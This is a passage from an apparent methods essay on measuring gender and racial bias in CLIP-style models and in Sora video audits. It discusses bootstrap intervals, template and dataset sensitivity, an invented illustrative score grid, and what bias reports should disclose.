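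With the grids as the unit of analysis, all 26 of their main tests were significant. A two-way bootstrap, which resamples both the grids and the prompts within each family (such as the 14 crime prompts), gave wider intervals. The interval for crime words ran from 1.1 to 17.2 points. The interval for one main result, that words for primates selected Black people in real FairFace photographs, now included zero.

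This bootstrap is the most useful of these checks for CLIP, because an association test also combines a sample of words with a sample of pictures. But it treats the sentence around the word as fixed. Azizi and colleagues tested the effect of that sentence separately, using four templates. The model selected the Black person more often for crime words than for "doctor" in 15 of 16 comparisons, but "CEO" compared with "person" gave +12 points in one template and −31 in another. The bootstrap also treats the model as fixed. Across the seven released versions of SteerViT, the crime result ranged from 2.4 to 9.2 points and averaged about 4.9. The headline figure comes from the most biased version, which Azizi and colleagues chose as the worst case.

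Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) used a third design in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*. They used four versions of CLIP to compare 220 face photographs, half of men and half of women, with phrases about jobs and activities. They averaged each phrase over several templates, so the results don't show how much the templates disagree. One bootstrap resampled the faces for each phrase and another resampled the phrases for each category of work, so neither measures the combined uncertainty from faces and phrases.

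Their most distinctive step is a label-swap baseline. They pooled all the faces, split them at random into two groups, and recalculated the scores. Splitting the faces by gender gave scores about twice as large on average, with ratios from 1.84 to 2.00. This comparison sensibly guards against reading meaning into noise, but it has two limits. Random splitting evens out every difference between the men's and women's photographs, including smiles and lighting, so a high ratio doesn't show that gender is the cause. The ratio also depends on the number of faces. With ten times as many, the random scores would shrink by a factor of about three, and the ratio would rise to between five and six with no change in the model.

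The design is more useful than the published numbers, because five of the six category scores lie outside their own 95% intervals. Domestic labour, for example, has a score of 1.180 and an interval printed as 0.097 to 0.080, with the limits in the wrong order.

### Thirty scores instead of one

None of these designs resamples the wording, the photographs and the encoder together. A small grid can at least vary all three. The table gives invented values of d for five templates, three encoders (A, B and C) and two face datasets (X and Y). A positive d means pleasant words are closer to men's faces.

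| Template | A on X | B on X | C on X | A on Y | B on Y | C on Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.37 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.53 |

A paper that happened to use template 1, encoder A and dataset X would report a large bias in favour of men (0.97), while one that used template 5, encoder C and dataset Y would report a medium bias in favour of women (−0.53). The mean of all 30 scores is 0.12, and 18 of them (60%) are positive.

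To find how much of the variance goes with the template, average the six scores for each template, subtract the overall mean, square the results, and add them up with a weight of six. Then divide by the sum of squares for all 30 scores:

$$\frac{6\,(0.30^2 + 0.15^2 + 0^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.35^2)}{3.47} = \frac{1.47}{3.47} = 42\%$$

The same calculation gives 35% for the face dataset and 6% for the encoder. The remaining 17% comes from combinations, such as a template that raises the score more on one dataset than on another. Some of this is expected, because the numerator of d multiplies the text difference vector by the image difference vector instead of adding separate effects. The percentages describe this grid, not the models in general. A tester who chose five nearly identical templates would find a much smaller share for wording.

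The grid also shows how a single reliability check can mislead. A leave-one-template-out check reveals no problem, since the mean stays positive whichever template is dropped, but dropping dataset X changes the mean to −0.08. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency, is 0.93 if the templates are treated as test items and the six columns as test-takers, which most researchers would call excellent. Alpha is high because the templates rank the columns in broadly the same order, but it doesn't account for differences between templates in where zero falls. A test can therefore give consistent rankings and still be useless for deciding the direction of a bias.

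If we treat the five templates as a random sample and everything else as fixed, a rough 95% interval for the mean runs from −0.19 to 0.43. Two datasets are enough to show that the photographs affect the score, but too few to give a useful interval of the same kind or to estimate the score on a third dataset.

### Comparing models, judging debiasing and reading a zero

A claim that one model is less biased than another should rest on matched pairs, which use the same template and photographs for both models, and should specify whether "less" means lower or closer to zero. In the grid, encoder A has a mean score of 0.22 and encoder C has a mean of 0.02, so C looks less biased. A scores higher than C in all ten matched pairs, so it leans more towards men than C does. But C is closer to zero in only six of the ten. When both scores are negative, C leans more towards women and is the more biased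 of the two. Ignoring signs, the average size of the scores is 0.34 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.31 for C, so B is the least biased by that standard.

The encoder accounts for only 6% of the variance, but the difference between A and C never changes direction. A factor that explains little of the variance can still support a firm comparison, as long as the tester holds the other inputs fixed.

Debiasing claims also depend on whether the scores start above or below zero. Suppose a method lowers every score in the grid by 0.30. On dataset X, the mean falls from 0.32 to 0.02, and 12 of the 15 scores move closer to zero. On dataset Y, the mean falls from −0.08 to −0.38, and 11 of the 15 move further away. A paper that tested only on X would report near-complete success. Testing on templates and photographs not used to develop the method would reveal some of these failures, provided that their scores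 before debiasing include both positive and negative values.

A score near zero is the hardest to interpret. Encoder C's mean of 0.02 has a rough interval, again based on the five templates, from −0.29 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with a modest bias in either direction. To argue that there is no bias, a tester would have to decide in advance what size is too small to matter and show that the whole interval falls inside that range. Even then, the test may be insensitive. In Husse and Spitz's results, CEAT gave BLOOM a gender score of 0.00, but its score for flowers and insects was only 0.08. The test barely detected the link between flowers and pleasantness, so its gender score can't show that BLOOM has no gender bias.

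### When CLIP is the measuring instrument

Audits of image and video generators often use CLIP, a separate model, to measure bias in the output. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Sora make 3,660 short videos, 30 for each group or concept. They passed 20 frames from each video through CLIP's image encoder, averaged the embeddings, and applied the WEAT formula to the averages. Videos of women were closer to pleasant videos than videos of men were, with an effect size (d) of 1.07.

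That figure mixes Sora's portrayal of men and women with CLIP's own associations. In the study of 131 CLIP models, women were on average closer to pleasant concepts. The encoder could therefore make the score favour women even if Sora gave men and women identical expressions. Running the same test on matched photographs of real people would give a baseline for the encoder alone. The paper doesn't name the version of CLIP it used, so readers can't look up its known biases.

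The test compares pictures with pictures, so CLIP receives no text template. The wording that can affect the score is instead in the Sora prompt. Sun and colleagues mostly used "A video of the face of a/an ___ on a gray background", and found that prompts with the word "working" produced videos more strongly associated with men.

They did check the test against human judgments. For jobs and awards with a significant bias, the direction of the score matched human counts of how many videos showed men or European Americans. They also report a correlation of 0.91 between the test's scores and human ratings of pleasantness for ten subjects. But they chose five very pleasant subjects, such as lakes and rainbows, and five very unpleasant ones, such as tumours and war, so the correlation mainly shows that CLIP can tell these extremes apart. Neither check covers the finding that women score as more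 pleasant than men.

The gender score for doctors was misleadingly close to zero (d = −0.04), even though human raters saw a man in more than 27 of the 30 videos. Sun and colleagues attribute this to occupational clothing, which affected how similar the doctors were to the plain videos of men and women. When they replaced the plain videos with videos of male and female doctors, so that the clothing no longer differed, d rose above 0.8.

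They also tried adding a sentence that asked Sora for unbiased output. The videos shifted towards women and Black people whatever the starting point, much like the uniform shift in the invented grid. This brought the scores for male-dominated jobs closer to zero, but it moved the gender score for Nobel Peace Prize winners from −0.10 to −0.23 or −0.26, depending on whether the sentence used the word "output" or "response". The fall in racial association for awards was significant with "output" but not with "response", although that doesn't prove that the two wordings have different effects.

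Some of the harm that Sun and colleagues attribute to these prompts depends on which score counts as neutral. The five jobs they classed as Black-associated started with an average score of 0.27 in favour of European Americans. A shift towards Black people could therefore have corrected part of an existing bias before overshooting.

### What to disclose

A bias report on CLIP, or on a generator that CLIP measures, should include the following:

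- **Every template, with its own score.** Adding a template to bare words moved a race score in CLIP from 1.05 to −1.20.
- **The photographs and any exclusions.** Berg and colleagues found more gender bias on FairFace than on UTKFace, and Hausladen and colleagues found the opposite after removing children and some racial groups.
- **The exact encoder and its training data.** In the work of Al Sahili and colleagues, a larger encoder had a smaller gender gap with OpenAI's data and usually a larger one with LAION's.
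- **The word lists exactly as entered.** Husse and Spitz attribute a reversal in GPT-2 to the difference between "chicken" and "fried-chicken".
- **The code and the full formula.** A coding error had turned ELMo's gender and career score negative.
- **The raw similarities next to d.** In CLIP, differences of a few thousandths can produce effect sizes above 1.
- **Which inputs the intervals cover.** One of Azizi and colleagues' main results lost its significance once they resampled prompts as well as pictures.
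- **A control test with a known answer.** Without BLOOM's weak flower score, its gender score of 0.00 would look like good news.
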